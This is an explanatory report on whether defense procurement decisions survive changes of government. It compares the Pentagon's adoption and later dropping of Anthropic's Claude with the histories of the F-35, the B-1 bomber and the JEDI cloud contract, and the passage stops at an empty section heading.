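# How durable are defense AI procurement decisions across changes of government?

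## What can outlast a government in a defense purchase

Defense procurement is how a country's armed forces buy weapons, equipment, software and services. Many purchases run for decades, far longer than the governments that make them, so a new president or prime minister has to decide which of a predecessor's contracts to keep. In the 2020s, armed forces began buying large language models, AI systems that read and write text. A handful of private companies build these models, mostly for civilian customers, and some set conditions on their use.

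The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense) bought one such model, Claude, from Anthropic. According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Anthropic became the first AI company to clear the Pentagon's hurdles for classified work in late 2024, under President Joe Biden, a Democrat. In July 2025, six months after Donald Trump, a Republican, took office, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. In February 2026, Trump and his defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply chain risk, a formal finding that bars a supplier's products from covered military contracts. Anthropic had refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The purchase therefore survived a change of president and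 party, but was later undone by the same administration that had expanded it.

A defense purchase has three parts, and a government can keep or undo each separately. The capability is what the military can do, in this case summarize large volumes of classified material with a language model. The supplier is the company that provides it, and the terms are the conditions on its use. The Pentagon kept the capability and dropped the supplier, Anthropic. It also rejected Anthropic's terms, arguing that defense software must be available for "all lawful purposes", according to Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

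An integrator connects other firms' AI models to military data and users. Palantir was the integrator for much of Claude's classified work, through a platform called the Maven Smart System, and it stayed. Its chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said in October 2026 that the Pentagon now used models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with models whose weights anyone can download (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

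### How the Pentagon buys

The US military usually buys aircraft, ships and missiles through a single competition, as *The Mechanisms and Value of Competition for Major Weapon Systems* (Dominy, Arnold and colleagues, 2011) describes. Two firms typically bid to develop the system. The winner works out the detailed design, sets up the tooling and builds test units, then sells the military one production lot each year under contracts for which no rival bids, which can go on for 20 years. Dominy and colleagues call this prize a franchise and conclude that it earns the winner more than a similarly risky investment elsewhere would. But the extra profit comes lot by lot and is not guaranteed. A service that is unhappy with a system can order fewer units, move money to a near substitute or cancel.

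Congress votes most defense money one year at a time, although some, particularly procurement money, stays available for longer. A program of record has its own approved requirement and its own line in the Pentagon's multi-year budget. That line does not oblige Congress to pay, but if nobody acts, a program with a line goes forward into the next budget, while an experiment without one ends when its money runs out. Officials also have reasons to defend a line, which the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, describes in *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026). The budget process demands long-range funding commitments before anyone fully understands a program's prospects, and offices then commit money quickly to avoid losing it to another program.

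Anthropic's 2025 agreement took a different form, the other transaction agreement, which lies outside the normal procurement rules. Officials and the company negotiate the terms from scratch. If a company wins a prototype agreement in a competition and completes the prototype successfully, the Pentagon can give it the production work without another competition. MITRE's *Expanding Other Transaction Authority* (2026) traces that path to the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2015. Congress further loosened the requirements, and a rule from the Department of Defense (2023) put the change into effect, so the original request for proposals no longer has to mention the follow-on work.

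Competitors have few ways to object. Congress has not expressly created a protest process for these agreements, and GAO generally lacks jurisdiction over such protests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. But under the U.S. Code (2023), follow-on production above $100 million requires notice to the congressional defense committees and an official's written finding that the production is essential to critical national security objectives.

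GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) reports that the Pentagon's yearly commitments through these agreements grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2016 to more than $18 billion in fiscal year 2024. In March 2025 Hegseth made them the default for programs on the Pentagon's software acquisition pathway. Over $16 billion of the 2024 commitments went to prototype agreements and $2 billion to production agreements. It is unknown how often a prototype turns into a lasting purchase, because the Pentagon does not systematically track the ordinary production contracts that grow out of prototypes.

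The published value of such an agreement is usually a contract ceiling, the most that the Pentagon may spend. The Department of War notice, reproduced by HigherGov (2025), a database of federal contracts, lists a ceiling of $200 million for Anthropic's agreement, of which the Pentagon committed $1,999,998, or 1 percent, at signing. Spending can stay far below the ceiling. The Army awarded Microsoft a ten-year production agreement worth up to $21.9 billion for an augmented-reality headset for soldiers, then cut it back. By June 2026 GAO estimated the program at $1.8 billion, and nearly 10,000 headsets were going into storage. The product had failed, but the Army still wanted the capability and planned a new prototyping program for it.

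A new product has to pass security review before anyone can install it on a classified network. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that even Microsoft Office takes many months to install. That delay favors the first product to be approved. Until shortly before March 2026, Claude was the only AI system that could operate in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

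### How it stops buying

Ending a purchase is legally simple. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2008) explains that most federal procurement contracts let the government terminate for convenience, which means ending the contract even though the contractor has done nothing wrong. The contractor has no matching right. It must stop work when the notice arrives, and the government pays for the work done, usually with a reasonable profit, plus the cost of winding up. The government can also terminate for default, but then it has to prove that the contractor failed. The Navy tried this in 1991 with the A-12 stealth attack aircraft and was still in litigation 16 years later. Other transaction agreements lie outside the regulation that requires the convenience clause, so the terms for ending one depend on what the two sides agreed.

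Contracts and programs can end separately. The Pentagon can cancel a program and still let a contract run to completion, as the Air Force did with its E-10A aircraft when only one payment remained before delivery. It can also terminate a contract and continue the program with another contractor.

In a 2008 report, GAO tested the common worry that ending a contract costs more than finishing it. Suppose the Pentagon has a fixed-price contract for $100 million, and the contractor has done $70 million of the work. The government owes the $70 million either way, so stopping is cheaper unless the winding-up bill exceeds the $30 million needed to finish. GAO found data on eight fully terminated weapon contracts worth over $100 million, all ended after 1995, and none had cost more to end than to complete. It concluded that sunk costs should not drive the decision, and that termination costs are generally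 not a compelling reason to continue a program that otherwise warrants ending. Changed military needs and tight budgets had driven the cancellations, including that of the Army's Crusader, a 60-ton howitzer suited to fighting Soviet forces in Europe.

The sample has only eight contracts, all of which the Pentagon ended, so it may miss cases where officials decided against ending a contract because doing so looked expensive. GAO reports one such case, in which the Pentagon decided for budget reasons to terminate its contract for the C-130J cargo plane, then reversed the decision, largely because estimates of the termination cost were higher than expected. A later GAO review described such estimates as having limited usefulness, since some of the uncertainty lasts until a program ends.

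The arithmetic also leaves out replacement. If the military still needs the capability, a government that ends the contract will have to buy something else. The switching cost, meaning the money, time and performance lost in changing suppliers, is a sound reason to hesitate, unlike money already spent.

### Where lock-in comes from

Lock-in occurs when changing a past choice costs more than keeping it, even if another choice would now be better. It has several sources, which affect warplanes and language models very differently. Military users reach a language model through a software interface, a standard set of requests that one program can send to another, and one company's model can replace another's behind that interface.

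Sunk cost is the weakest source of durability, for the reason GAO gives. It can still sway officials who dislike admitting a loss, but it often doesn't. GAO reports that in April 2026 the Space Force ended a new ground control system for GPS satellites after more than 13 years of work and over $7 billion in spending. The Pentagon also has less sunk cost in AI models, because companies develop them largely for a civilian market and the Pentagon pays for access and adaptation.

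Retraining matters more, because people who use a model for months learn which requests it handles badly and which answers need a second look. Kahn worries that after a switch they will keep checking for the old model's mistakes while the new one makes different ones. In March 2026 Pentagon users warned that replacing Claude could take 18 months, according to Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026). Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic, told Vincent and other reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved by September 10. Michael had good reason to call the move painless, so his dates are better evidence than his remark that users prefer the new models.

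Data and connections tie the buyer to the integrator more than to the model's maker. The files, permissions and users' routines sit in the software around the model, which in Maven's case is Palantir's. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that installing a different model is simple, but redoing the integrations one by one is slow. Sankar went further, saying that replacing Claude had no operational impact, though he has a commercial interest in that claim because he credits the ability to switch models with driving Palantir's commercial growth. Replacing Palantir would mean moving everything that the models plug into. The one exception on the model side is that Anthropic's 2025 agreement called for prototypes fine-tuned, or further trained, on Defense Department data, and that tuning does not carry over to a rival's model.

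Security approval locked in the supplier for as long as Claude had no approved rival. Michael now calls relying on a single model a mistake, regardless of the dispute with Anthropic. Once several companies are approved, approval protects them from newcomers but does little to protect them from one another.

The remaining sources of durability are political, and they barely apply to AI models. Factories in many legislators' districts make parts for a warplane, and those legislators vote to keep the production lines open, but a language model has no production line. Allies who fly the same aircraft share the costs of building and maintaining it, so one country's exit raises costs for the rest. A model's other customers lose little when the Pentagon leaves, though allies who adopt the same integrator's platform would have more at stake.

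Statute is the most durable protection for a purchase, because a president cannot undo it alone. In the 2010s Congress repeatedly barred the Air Force from retiring the A-10 attack plane. Congress first gave the Pentagon authority to use other transaction agreements in 1989, for research, and has widened that authority under presidents of both parties. Anthropic's limits on use rested on the company's own policy and agreements rather than on statute, so a single administration could refuse them.

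### Which government changed

A change of government means a new president or prime minister, from the same party or another. Since Jimmy Carter took office in 1977, the U.S. presidency has passed to the other party seven times and within a party only once, from Ronald Reagan to George H. W. Bush in 1989. It is therefore hard to separate the effect of a new leader from that of a new party using American cases. Canada offers a little evidence about a change of leader within a party, since Mark Carney succeeded Justin Trudeau as prime minister in March 2025 and both are Liberals.

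In Canada, a new majority in the legislature usually arrives together with a new prime minister, who needs the confidence of the House of Commons. In the United States, the majority can change while the president stays in office. Control of the House of Representatives changed in the middle of a presidency in 1995, 2007, 2011, 2019 and 2023. These changes matter to procurement because Congress approves the funding and can write a purchase into law.

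| President | Party | In office | Change from predecessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jimmy Carter | Democrat | 1977–1981 | New party |
| Ronald Reagan | Republican | 1981–1989 | New party |
| George H. W. Bush | Republican | 1989–1993 | Same party |
| Bill Clinton | Democrat | 1993–2001 | New party |
| George W. Bush | Republican | 2001–2009 | New party |
| Barack Obama | Democrat | 2009–2017 | New party |
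| Donald Trump | Republican | 2017–2021 | New party |
| Joe Biden | Democrat | 2021–2025 | New party |
| Donald Trump | Republican | 2025– | New party |

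## Two warplanes that met a hostile new government: the F-35 and the B-1

The F-35 fighter has stayed in development or production through five changes of president, all of them between parties. Jimmy Carter cancelled production of the B-1 bomber five months after taking office, but his successor, Ronald Reagan, ordered 100. In Canada, one government planned to buy the F-35, the next promised not to but later signed for 88, and a third put that deal under review. Both countries needed combat aircraft throughout, so that need may have saved the planes, and lock-in may have had little to do with it.

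### The F-35 under five presidents

The F-35 program began in late 1993, Bill Clinton's first year in office, after his administration reviewed the country's defense plans. According to the Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF) Program* (2020), the Pentagon meant it to replace two abandoned projects, the Navy's A-12 and a planned Air Force successor to the F-16. In 1994 Congress told the Pentagon to include a Marine Corps project too, because three separate designs would cost more. The F-35 therefore comes in three versions, one for ordinary runways, one for aircraft carriers and one that can land vertically.

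In November 1996, under President Clinton, the Pentagon picked Boeing and Lockheed Martin to compete by building and flying two test aircraft each. It chose Lockheed's design in October 2001, nine months into George W. Bush's presidency, giving the company the kind of long franchise that Dominy and colleagues describe.

The F-35 program's most serious legal test came in 2010, under Barack Obama. In February Ashton Carter, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, extended development by 13 months, although a Pentagon estimating team had concluded that it needed another 30. He also withheld $614 million in fees from Lockheed for poor performance and cut 122 aircraft from the next five years of purchases. In March the Pentagon announced that the average cost of an aircraft had grown by 57 to 89 percent over the original plan, after inflation. Growth on that scale breaches the Nunn-McCurdy Act, under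 which a program can continue only if the Pentagon certifies to Congress that it is essential to national security. The Pentagon certified the F-35 in June. Two years later it pushed 179 more aircraft beyond its five-year plan, which took $15.1 billion out of near-term budgets.

Donald Trump attacked the F-35 program before he took office. In December 2016 he wrote on Twitter that its cost was "out of control". Ten days later he wrote that he had asked Boeing to price a comparable version of its F/A-18 Super Hornet. In February 2017 the Pentagon and Lockheed agreed on the next production lot, at $95 million for each Air Force jet, down from $102 million in the lot before. Trump took credit for the saving, but the price had been falling from lot to lot for years and fell again afterwards, to $89 million, so his intervention can explain at most part of the drop. He did not cut the program,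 and in 2019 he publicly welcomed Japan's decision to buy 105 more of the jets.

The terms of the purchase changed more than the supplier or the aircraft did. Before the fourth production lot, the government alone paid for cost overruns that arose from building jets while still developing them. In lots five to seven, it split them equally with Lockheed. From lot eight, Lockheed was liable for the whole of any overrun and kept 80 percent of any saving. In 2016 the two sides could not agree on lot nine, so the government used its right to impose a contract. The government could hardly replace Lockheed, but it could still push the company into a worse deal. Its leverage had limits, though. GAO found that later incentive fees for on-time delivery let the contractor deliver aircraft up to 60 days late and still earn some of the money.

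Under Joe Biden, the Pentagon approved full-rate production of the F-35 in March 2024, more than a decade behind schedule and after the estimated cost had grown by $250 billion. Trump's second administration has kept buying the jet. Its September 2025 contract brought two production lots to 296 jets for $24.3 billion, according to Forecast International's *Lockheed Martin Secures F-35 Contract for 296 Fighters* (2025). The United States still plans to buy 2,470. Breaking Defense's *F-35 lifetime price tag dips beneath $2 trillion even as buying costs* (2026) puts the latest Pentagon estimate for developing and buying them at $536.3 billion, up from $485.2 billion two years earlier. Including the cost of flying them into the 2080s, the estimate is $1.93 trillion.

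Performance does not explain this durability. The share of time that an F-35 could perform at least one of its missions fell from 67 percent in fiscal year 2021 to 44 percent in fiscal year 2025, according to GAO's *Actions Needed to Ensure Updated Strategy Improves Persistent Readiness Challenges* (2026).

Successive administrations have mostly slowed the buying of F-35s and left the planned total alone. The total has shrunk by 17 percent since 1996, when the Pentagon expected to buy 2,978 aircraft, and most of that cut came from a Navy and Marine Corps decision in 2003. The Air Force's share has stood at 1,763 since 1997. The Air Force once planned to buy 80 a year and finish by about 2034, but it asked for 48 in fiscal year 2020 and 42 in fiscal year 2025, and the Pentagon now expects to be buying until the mid-2040s. Slower buying saves a president money now and avoids a fight over cancellation,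 but it also keeps the aircraft in the plans of future presidents.

### What made stopping expensive

The Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Lightning II* (2024) cites Lockheed's figure of 1,650 F-35 suppliers in 47 states. Congress has often bought more of the jets than the Pentagon wanted. For fiscal year 2020 it funded 98 F-35s across the services, 20 more than the administration had requested, and for fiscal year 2024 it added three to the Air Force's request for 48. Jobs are unlikely to be the only reason, since some legislators want a larger air force, but a president who tried to end the program would face a Congress that has tended to buy more jets than requested.

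The F-35's second engine shows that this kind of support can survive a change of president but end when Congress changes. In the mid-1990s Congress told the Pentagon to develop a rival to Pratt & Whitney's engine, and General Electric and Rolls-Royce took on the work. Bush proposed ending it in three successive budgets and Obama did the same in his first, but Congress restored the money each time. Republicans took control of the House of Representatives in January 2011, and the next month the House voted to stop the funding, even though its new speaker, John Boehner, came from Ohio, where General Electric was developing the engine. The two companies abandoned the project that December. The second engine was also easier to drop than the aircraft, because Pratt & Whitney's engine was already in production and Connecticut, where it is built, stood to gain what Ohio lost.

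Early production also made the F-35 harder to cancel. The Pentagon began buying the aircraft in fiscal year 2007 but did not start formal operational testing until December 2018, when it had 873 unresolved deficiencies, 13 of them serious enough to affect safety or combat capability. By the time testing ended, Lockheed had built more than 990. An official who doubted the F-35 in 2001 could have questioned whether to buy an unproven aircraft, but by 2018 the choice was whether to repair a large fleet or replace it. The money already spent should not have affected that choice, for the reasons GAO gives, but the fleet did matter because the services had organized pilots, mechanics and bases around it, and any substitute would have needed its own.

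Contracts also run past elections. In December 2025 the Pentagon added $1.14 billion to an agreement for parts that take a long time to make, covering 65 jets in one future lot and 133 in the next (Smith, 2025). The work runs through December 2030, almost two years after the current presidential term ends. The next president could stop it but would have to pay the usual termination costs.

Foreign orders also make the program harder to quit. Nineteen other countries have bought or ordered the F-35. The Pentagon's 2023 estimate of the price per jet assumed 918 foreign sales, about 27 percent of planned production, alongside 2,470 American ones. If foreign orders disappeared, the United States would pay more for each of its own jets. Because of this risk, Congress authorized extra American purchases in fiscal year 2020, within the existing budget, if they would offset a cut in a partner country's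 order.

But no single ally holds much power over the program. Turkey had planned to buy 100 F-35s, and its factories made parts for every F-35. The United States expelled Turkey from the program in 2019 for acquiring a Russian air defense system. Congress then paid to find other sources for the Turkish parts and moved some of Turkey's jets to the US Air Force. Projected foreign sales still rose in 2019 because other allies ordered more.

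### Canada's changes of mind

In July 2010 the Conservative government of Stephen Harper announced that Canada would buy 65 F-35s without a competition, for about C$9 billion, with deliveries from 2016. In 2012 the auditor general found that the defence department had understated the lifetime cost to Parliament, and Harper's government froze the purchase. The plan had been stalled for more than three years when Justin Trudeau, the Liberal leader, promised in the 2015 election campaign not to buy the F-35 and to hold an open competition for a cheaper aircraft. After winning, he dropped the plan at almost no cost, because Harper's government had never signed a contract.

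Trudeau's government kept open the option of buying the F-35. Canada paid a further $30 million in 2017 to remain a formal partner in the program. Meanwhile, the government chose 18 Super Hornets as a stopgap, but dropped them after Boeing brought a trade complaint against the Canadian manufacturer Bombardier. It instead bought used F/A-18s from Australia, similar to the jets Canada already flew. In 2019 it also changed its procurement rules so that the F-35 could still compete, as the Congressional Research Service notes. Canada normally requires bidders to guarantee work for Canadian firms, which conflicted with the F-35 partner countries' agreement that their companies would compete for contracts on merit.

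The competition gave 60 percent of its points to military performance, 20 percent to cost and 20 percent to economic benefits. The government ruled out Boeing in 2021, which left the F-35 and the Gripen, built by the Swedish firm Saab. It selected the F-35 in March 2022, a month after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In January 2023 it announced a deal for 88 jets, which the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note* attributes to "an open, fair and transparent competition". Since 2015, the F-35 had matured and its price had fallen, the existing fleet had aged, and the war had made flying alongside the United States and other allies more pressing. Trudeau had promised both to exclude the F-35 and to hold an open competition, and his government kept only the second promise.

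The delay was costly, though it is hard to say by how much. In 2018 the auditor general reported that the defence department expected to spend almost C$3 billion beyond its existing budgets on buying and operating stopgap aircraft and extending the life of the old ones. Harper's plan worked out at about C$138 million per jet, with spares and other equipment, and the C$19 billion deal of 2023 at about C$216 million. That comparison overstates the cost of the delay, because prices in general had risen and the Canadian dollar had fallen from near parity with the US dollar to about 75 US cents. In June 2025 the auditor general put the cost of the 88 jets at C$27.7 billion, plus at least C$5.5 billion for the weapons and buildings needed to use them fully. Inflation and exchange rates also caused part of that increase.

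Canada lost time as well. The defence department now expects the first aircraft to arrive in Canada in 2028 and the fleet to become fully operational between 2032 and 2034, according to the Government of Canada's *Future Fighter Capability Project*. But by waiting, Canada avoided the early production lots, which cost more in US dollars and needed more repairs.

Mark Carney, also a Liberal, reopened the deal on March 14, 2025, the day he succeeded Trudeau. He thought Canada relied too heavily on the American defense industry, and Trump, by then back in office, had started a trade war with Canada. Q107's *Canada's defence review makes case to stick with F-35 jets* cites two people familiar with the review as saying that the military officials who ran it argued strongly for keeping all 88 jets but made no formal recommendation. The review should have ended around September 2025, but CP24 (2026)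 reported that trade tension and the idea of splitting the fleet with Gripens had delayed it. The defence minister, David McGuinty, told a Senate committee that jets from other countries were under consideration.

Canada kept spending on the F-35 while it reviewed the purchase. TWZ reported in 2025 that the government had committed to the first 16 jets, paid in full for four and bought parts for eight more. Cosh (2026) reported in *David McGuinty Announces $4 Billion For F-35 Transition Project* new money in October 2026 to bring the aircraft into service. That month the air force received its first two jets, at a training base in Arizona. McGuinty said the full order was still under review and that he would take all the time he needed, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada still reviewing F-35 purchase* (2026).

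The main question in the review is now how many F-35s to buy beyond the 16. *Ottawa eying larger fighter jet fleet of F-35s and Gripens* (Charron, 2026) cites industry sources who said the government was considering a mixed fleet of more than 88 aircraft. Stephen Fuhr, the minister responsible for defence procurement and a former fighter pilot, has called the F-35 unaffordable (Buckby, 2026, *Canada Signed an Agreement to Buy 88 Lockheed Martin F-35A Fighter Jets*). In 2023, the parliamentary budget officer estimated that the fleet would cost C$73.9 billion over 45 years, according to Global News. Saab has lined up Canadian aerospace firms to build Gripens in Canada if it wins an order (Pugliese, 2026, *If Canada picks the Gripen fighter, these local firms would help Saab*). Those jobs would give the Gripen the kind of domestic support that protects the F-35 in the United States, but Canada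 would still rely on American suppliers because the current Gripen uses a General Electric engine.

A second type of fighter would also need its own simulators, spare parts and trained mechanics, so a split fleet would cost more to run. This is a real switching cost that grows with every F-35 Canada accepts, so stopping at 16 would be easier in 2026 than in 2030.

### The B-1: cancelled in 1977, ordered in 1981

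The B-1 faced a hostile president much earlier in its life than the F-35 did. In 1970 the Air Force chose the company that became Rockwell International to build a bomber that could fly low and fast into Soviet territory, and planned to buy about 240. The first prototype flew in December 1974. By 1977 the expected price was around $100 million each. Carter had called the aircraft wasteful during his 1976 campaign, and Congress that year limited monthly spending on production until after the next inauguration, so that whoever won the election could decide. Gerald Ford's administration signed the first production contracts in December 1976, a month after Ford lost, but the limit kept the sums small.

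On June 30, 1977, Carter cancelled production of the B-1. He chose instead to arm the existing B-52 bombers with cruise missiles, which could be launched from outside Soviet air defenses. He cancelled even though Rockwell had placed subcontracts in most states, as Lockheed later did. Early the next year, Congress agreed to take back money it had already voted for two more aircraft. When Carter made his decision, only a handful of prototypes existed and the workforce was just beginning to tool up. The Air Force had no fleet to support and had not retrained its crews, and no ally had placed an order.

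Carter continued the testing, however, which he said would be insurance in case the cruise missile ran into trouble. The fourth prototype first flew in February 1979, more than 18 months after the cancellation, and flights continued until April 1981, three months into Reagan's presidency. The tests cost far less than production would have, and they kept the engineering team, the aircraft and a growing body of flight data available throughout Carter's term.

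In 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Congress passed a law telling the Pentagon to develop a new bomber and have it in service by 1987. The law did not name the B-1, and the candidates were a revised B-1, a stretched version of General Dynamics' FB-111 bomber, and a new stealth aircraft. Only the B-1 had already flown as a full-size bomber built for the mission. In October 1981 Reagan, who had campaigned on reviving the B-1, ordered 100 of them and continued to develop the stealth bomber, later called the B-2, for the 1990s. Rockwell won the contract in January 1982 and delivered the last of the 100 aircraft in 1988.

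The B-1 design outlasted its original supplier. The Air Force revived it with large changes as the B-1B, which carried more weight, reflected much less radar energy and gave up much of the original's top speed. It could also launch cruise missiles, the weapon that Carter had preferred. Rockwell had no guarantee of the work in 1981, since General Dynamics or a stealth team could have won it. Rockwell returned because no other company could build that design quickly. It had stayed in business without the B-1 by building the Space Shuttle orbiters. General Electric, which made the bomber's engines, had used the same engine core in the CFM56, an airliner engine it developed with the French company Snecma. In 1996 Boeing bought Rockwell's aerospace and defense business, and the Air Force went on flying B-1s with a different company supporting them.

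### Did the need save the planes?

The need for a bomber that could threaten the Soviet Union never went away, and the Air Force wanted one throughout. Carter accepted that need in 1977 but met it with a cheaper system than the B-1. The need grew as relations with the Soviet Union worsened between 1977 and 1981, which helps to explain why Congress asked for a new bomber. It does not explain the choice of Rockwell's design, since rival aircraft could have met the same need. The B-1 had an advantage over them because more than six years of test flights had made it the quickest route to a new bomber. This was path dependence, in which early choices make later ones easier or harder. It fell short of lock-in, because Reagan would have faced no penalty for choosing another aircraft.

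After the A-12 ended, the Navy still wanted a stealthy attack plane, and the Air Force still wanted a successor to the F-16. The Pentagon dropped both projects and started a new one to meet the same needs, which became the F-35. It later bought some alternatives to the F-35 as well, including the F-15EX, which the Air Force began acquiring partly because it costs less to fly. Military need can explain why the United States keeps buying fighters, but not why presidents with serious doubts about the F-35 have slowed it or haggled over its price without ever replacing it. The F-35's existing fleet, suppliers and foreign orders explain that better.

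Canada is the strongest case for the rival explanation, that the F-35 survived on its merits. Between 2015 and 2022 the government had no F-35s and no contract for them, and it had publicly promised not to buy the plane, yet an open competition still led to the F-35. The aircraft's merits must explain much of that outcome. But one of those merits was that the United States and many other allies already flew it. Canada's partnership in the program had also kept the F-35 option cheap.

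Events since 2025 point the other way. The stated requirement remained at least 88 fighters, and the military officials who ran the review favored the full order, but the government has treated only the 16 jets it had committed to as settled. Carney felt able to reopen the purchase of the other 72, even though they meet the same need. The need itself is also open to dispute. According to Duggan (2026), Gregory Guillot, the American general who commands Norad, the joint US-Canadian air defense command, told a congressional panel in March 2026 that fighters like the F-35 are not needed to defend North America's borders and are better suited to attacking targets overseas.

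This comparison covers only a handful of decisions about two aircraft, both of a kind that takes a decade to develop, so it cannot settle how much each cause contributed. It does suggest that a government that still wants language models can drop one company's model, as Carter dropped the B-1, particularly if other companies' models can do the work. A company like Anthropic is also in something like Rockwell's position after 1977. Revenue from civilian customers funds Claude's continued development, so Claude would still be available, and probably better, if a later president wanted it back.

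## The Pentagon's cloud contracts: JEDI and its successor

Cloud computing means renting storage, servers and software over the internet. The Pentagon buys it much as it buys language models, from companies such as Amazon and Microsoft that built their products for civilian customers and would have kept building them without a defense contract. In October 2019, under Trump, the Pentagon chose Microsoft as the only supplier for a contract called JEDI (Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure). It cancelled the contract in July 2021, under Biden.

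The Pentagon's plan to use commercial clouds predates JEDI. A December 2011 law, enacted under Obama, required the Pentagon to write a strategy for moving to the cloud. The federal Cloud First policy at the time encouraged agencies to stop maintaining their own servers, as WTOP News' *America 250* (2026) recounts. From 2014, military organizations could buy cloud services separately. In September 2017, during Trump's first year in office, Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan set up a group to speed up the move, and JEDI grew out of its work.

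### Why the Pentagon wanted one supplier

The Pentagon asked for bids on the JEDI contract on July 26, 2018. The contract would fix prices and terms, and military offices would place orders under it as they needed services. Orders could total up to $10 billion over ten years if the Pentagon used every option to extend. The first period lasted only two years and guaranteed the winner $1 million, so even a sole supplier could count on little of the $10 billion.

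Federal rules favor splitting contracts of this kind among several companies, so officials had to justify choosing one. According to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Report on the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) Cloud Procurement* (2020), the contracting officer decided that a single award would bring better terms and prices, that running several contracts would cost more than it was worth, and that several awards would not serve the government's interests. Officials also argued that data spread over several clouds would be harder to secure and combine. The inspector general concluded that the decision was lawful and reasonable.

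In October 2018 two Republican members of the House, Steve Womack and Tom Cole, told the inspector general that a single award went against industry practice and that some requirements seemed written for one company. Competitors assumed that company was Amazon.

### Three years of objections

A company that thinks an agency broke the rules in a competition can file a bid protest with GAO or the Court of Federal Claims. Oracle filed one with GAO 11 days after the request for bids. It argued that a single award was illegal and that the requirements shut out competitors, and later added that officials had conflicts of interest. One Pentagon employee had worked on the early planning and then joined Amazon. The inspector general later found that he had broken ethics rules, but the contracting officer found that he had not skewed the competition.

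GAO rejected Oracle's protest in November 2018, and the court ruled for the Pentagon in July 2019. The court found that Oracle had not been unfairly excluded, even if the procurement was flawed, because Oracle had admitted that it could not meet one of the minimum requirements. Oracle (2021) complained in a petition to the Supreme Court that the lower courts had excused violations of federal law as harmless. The Supreme Court declined the case in October 2021, three months after the Pentagon cancelled the contract.

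Google withdrew from the JEDI competition in October 2018 without bidding, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the AI principles it had published that year. Of the companies that bid, only Amazon and Microsoft remained by the summer of 2019.

On July 18, 2019, Trump said that he had received "tremendous complaints" about the contract and would look at it closely. *Lawmakers to Trump* (Superville and O'Brien, 2019) reports that some lawmakers urged him to delay it and others urged him not to. Mark Esper, the new defense secretary, announced a review within days of taking office. In October he withdrew from the matter because his son worked for IBM, which had bid on the contract. Esper's deputy, David Norquist, let the competition go ahead unchanged, and on October 25 the Pentagon announced that Microsoft had won.

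Amazon sued the next month. It argued that the Pentagon had made errors in scoring the bids because Trump wanted to harm the company. A former aide to Jim Mattis, Esper's predecessor, had written that Trump told Mattis in 2018 to "screw Amazon" out of the chance to bid.

In February 2020 the court ordered the Pentagon to stop work on JEDI while the case went on. The judge thought Amazon would probably prove that evaluators had misjudged one part of Microsoft's proposal. The order rested on this technical point and did not depend on whether Trump had interfered.

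The evidence on interference is incomplete. The officials who scored the bids and chose Microsoft told the inspector general that nobody had pressed them to favor either company, and the White House did not know who most of them were. But Pentagon lawyers, citing a presidential privilege, told several witnesses not to answer questions about contacts with the White House. The inspector general therefore could not establish how much administration officials had discussed the contract with the Pentagon's leaders.

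The Pentagon reconsidered the bids and chose Microsoft again in September 2020, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Didn't Waive Trump Bias Claim in $10B JEDI Contract Case* (2021). Amazon continued to contest the award, and the court's order stayed in place.

### What ended JEDI

Biden took office on January 20, 2021, and the Pentagon cancelled JEDI on July 6. The change of president, the lawsuit over the contract, and an outdated requirement could each explain the decision.

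The evidence is strongest for the lawsuit as an explanation for the cancellation, because Pentagon officials had warned Congress in late January that they might scrap the contract if the court allowed Amazon's claim about Trump to proceed (Fortune, 2021). On April 28 the judge, Patricia Campbell-Smith, allowed the claim to proceed, which meant Amazon's lawyers could seek to question Trump and his former officials under oath (Doubleday, 2021, *Judge denies motion to dismiss Amazon's complaint about Trump influence*). The Pentagon canceled the contract about ten weeks later. It was facing a year or more of further litigation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft, Amazon to Split Contract as $10 Billion Deal Canceled*, and its forces still lacked the cloud services they needed.

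The Pentagon attributed JEDI's cancellation to evolving requirements and advances in the industry, according to the announcement reproduced in Intelligence Community News' *DoD cancels JEDI Cloud contract*. In remarks published by the Air Force Sustainment Center, John Sherman, the acting chief information officer, said that JEDI dated from a time when the department understood the cloud less well, and that a single supplier could not do what several could. The Pentagon acted on this view by seeking at least two suppliers rather than rerunning the competition for one.

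Still, the Pentagon had confirmed Microsoft as its only supplier ten months earlier, and an agency in court has an obvious reason to prefer an explanation that concedes nothing to the other side. The lawsuits were also much of the reason the contract became outdated, since the court's order alone held up the work for almost 17 months.

There is little direct evidence that the change of president mattered. The Justice Department asked the court to dismiss Amazon's claim while Trump was in office, and the request still stood when the judge ruled three months into Biden's term (Shepardson, 2021, *U.S. judge declines to dismiss Amazon allegations Trump interfered in JEDI contract*). The warning to Congress came when the new administration was only days old, so officials had probably reached that view under Trump. Biden's appointees did have less reason to defend the award, and a re-elected Trump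 might have fought on to avoid testifying, so the election may have brought the end forward. But the same court order would have blocked him, and the requirement would have grown even older during the delay.

Two other features of JEDI made it easy to undo. Military users had not moved onto Microsoft's system under the contract when the court stopped work, so the Pentagon could switch with little expense or disruption. Carter had the same advantage with the B-1 in 1977. Amazon was also the only other finalist, so it could plausibly claim that it would have won a fair contest. Oracle could not make that claim, and it lost its challenge even though it raised the broader objection that the Pentagon should not have relied on one company.

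A losing bidder would find this route much harder in a dispute over an AI model like Claude, because protests against other transaction agreements are restricted.

### Four suppliers in place of one

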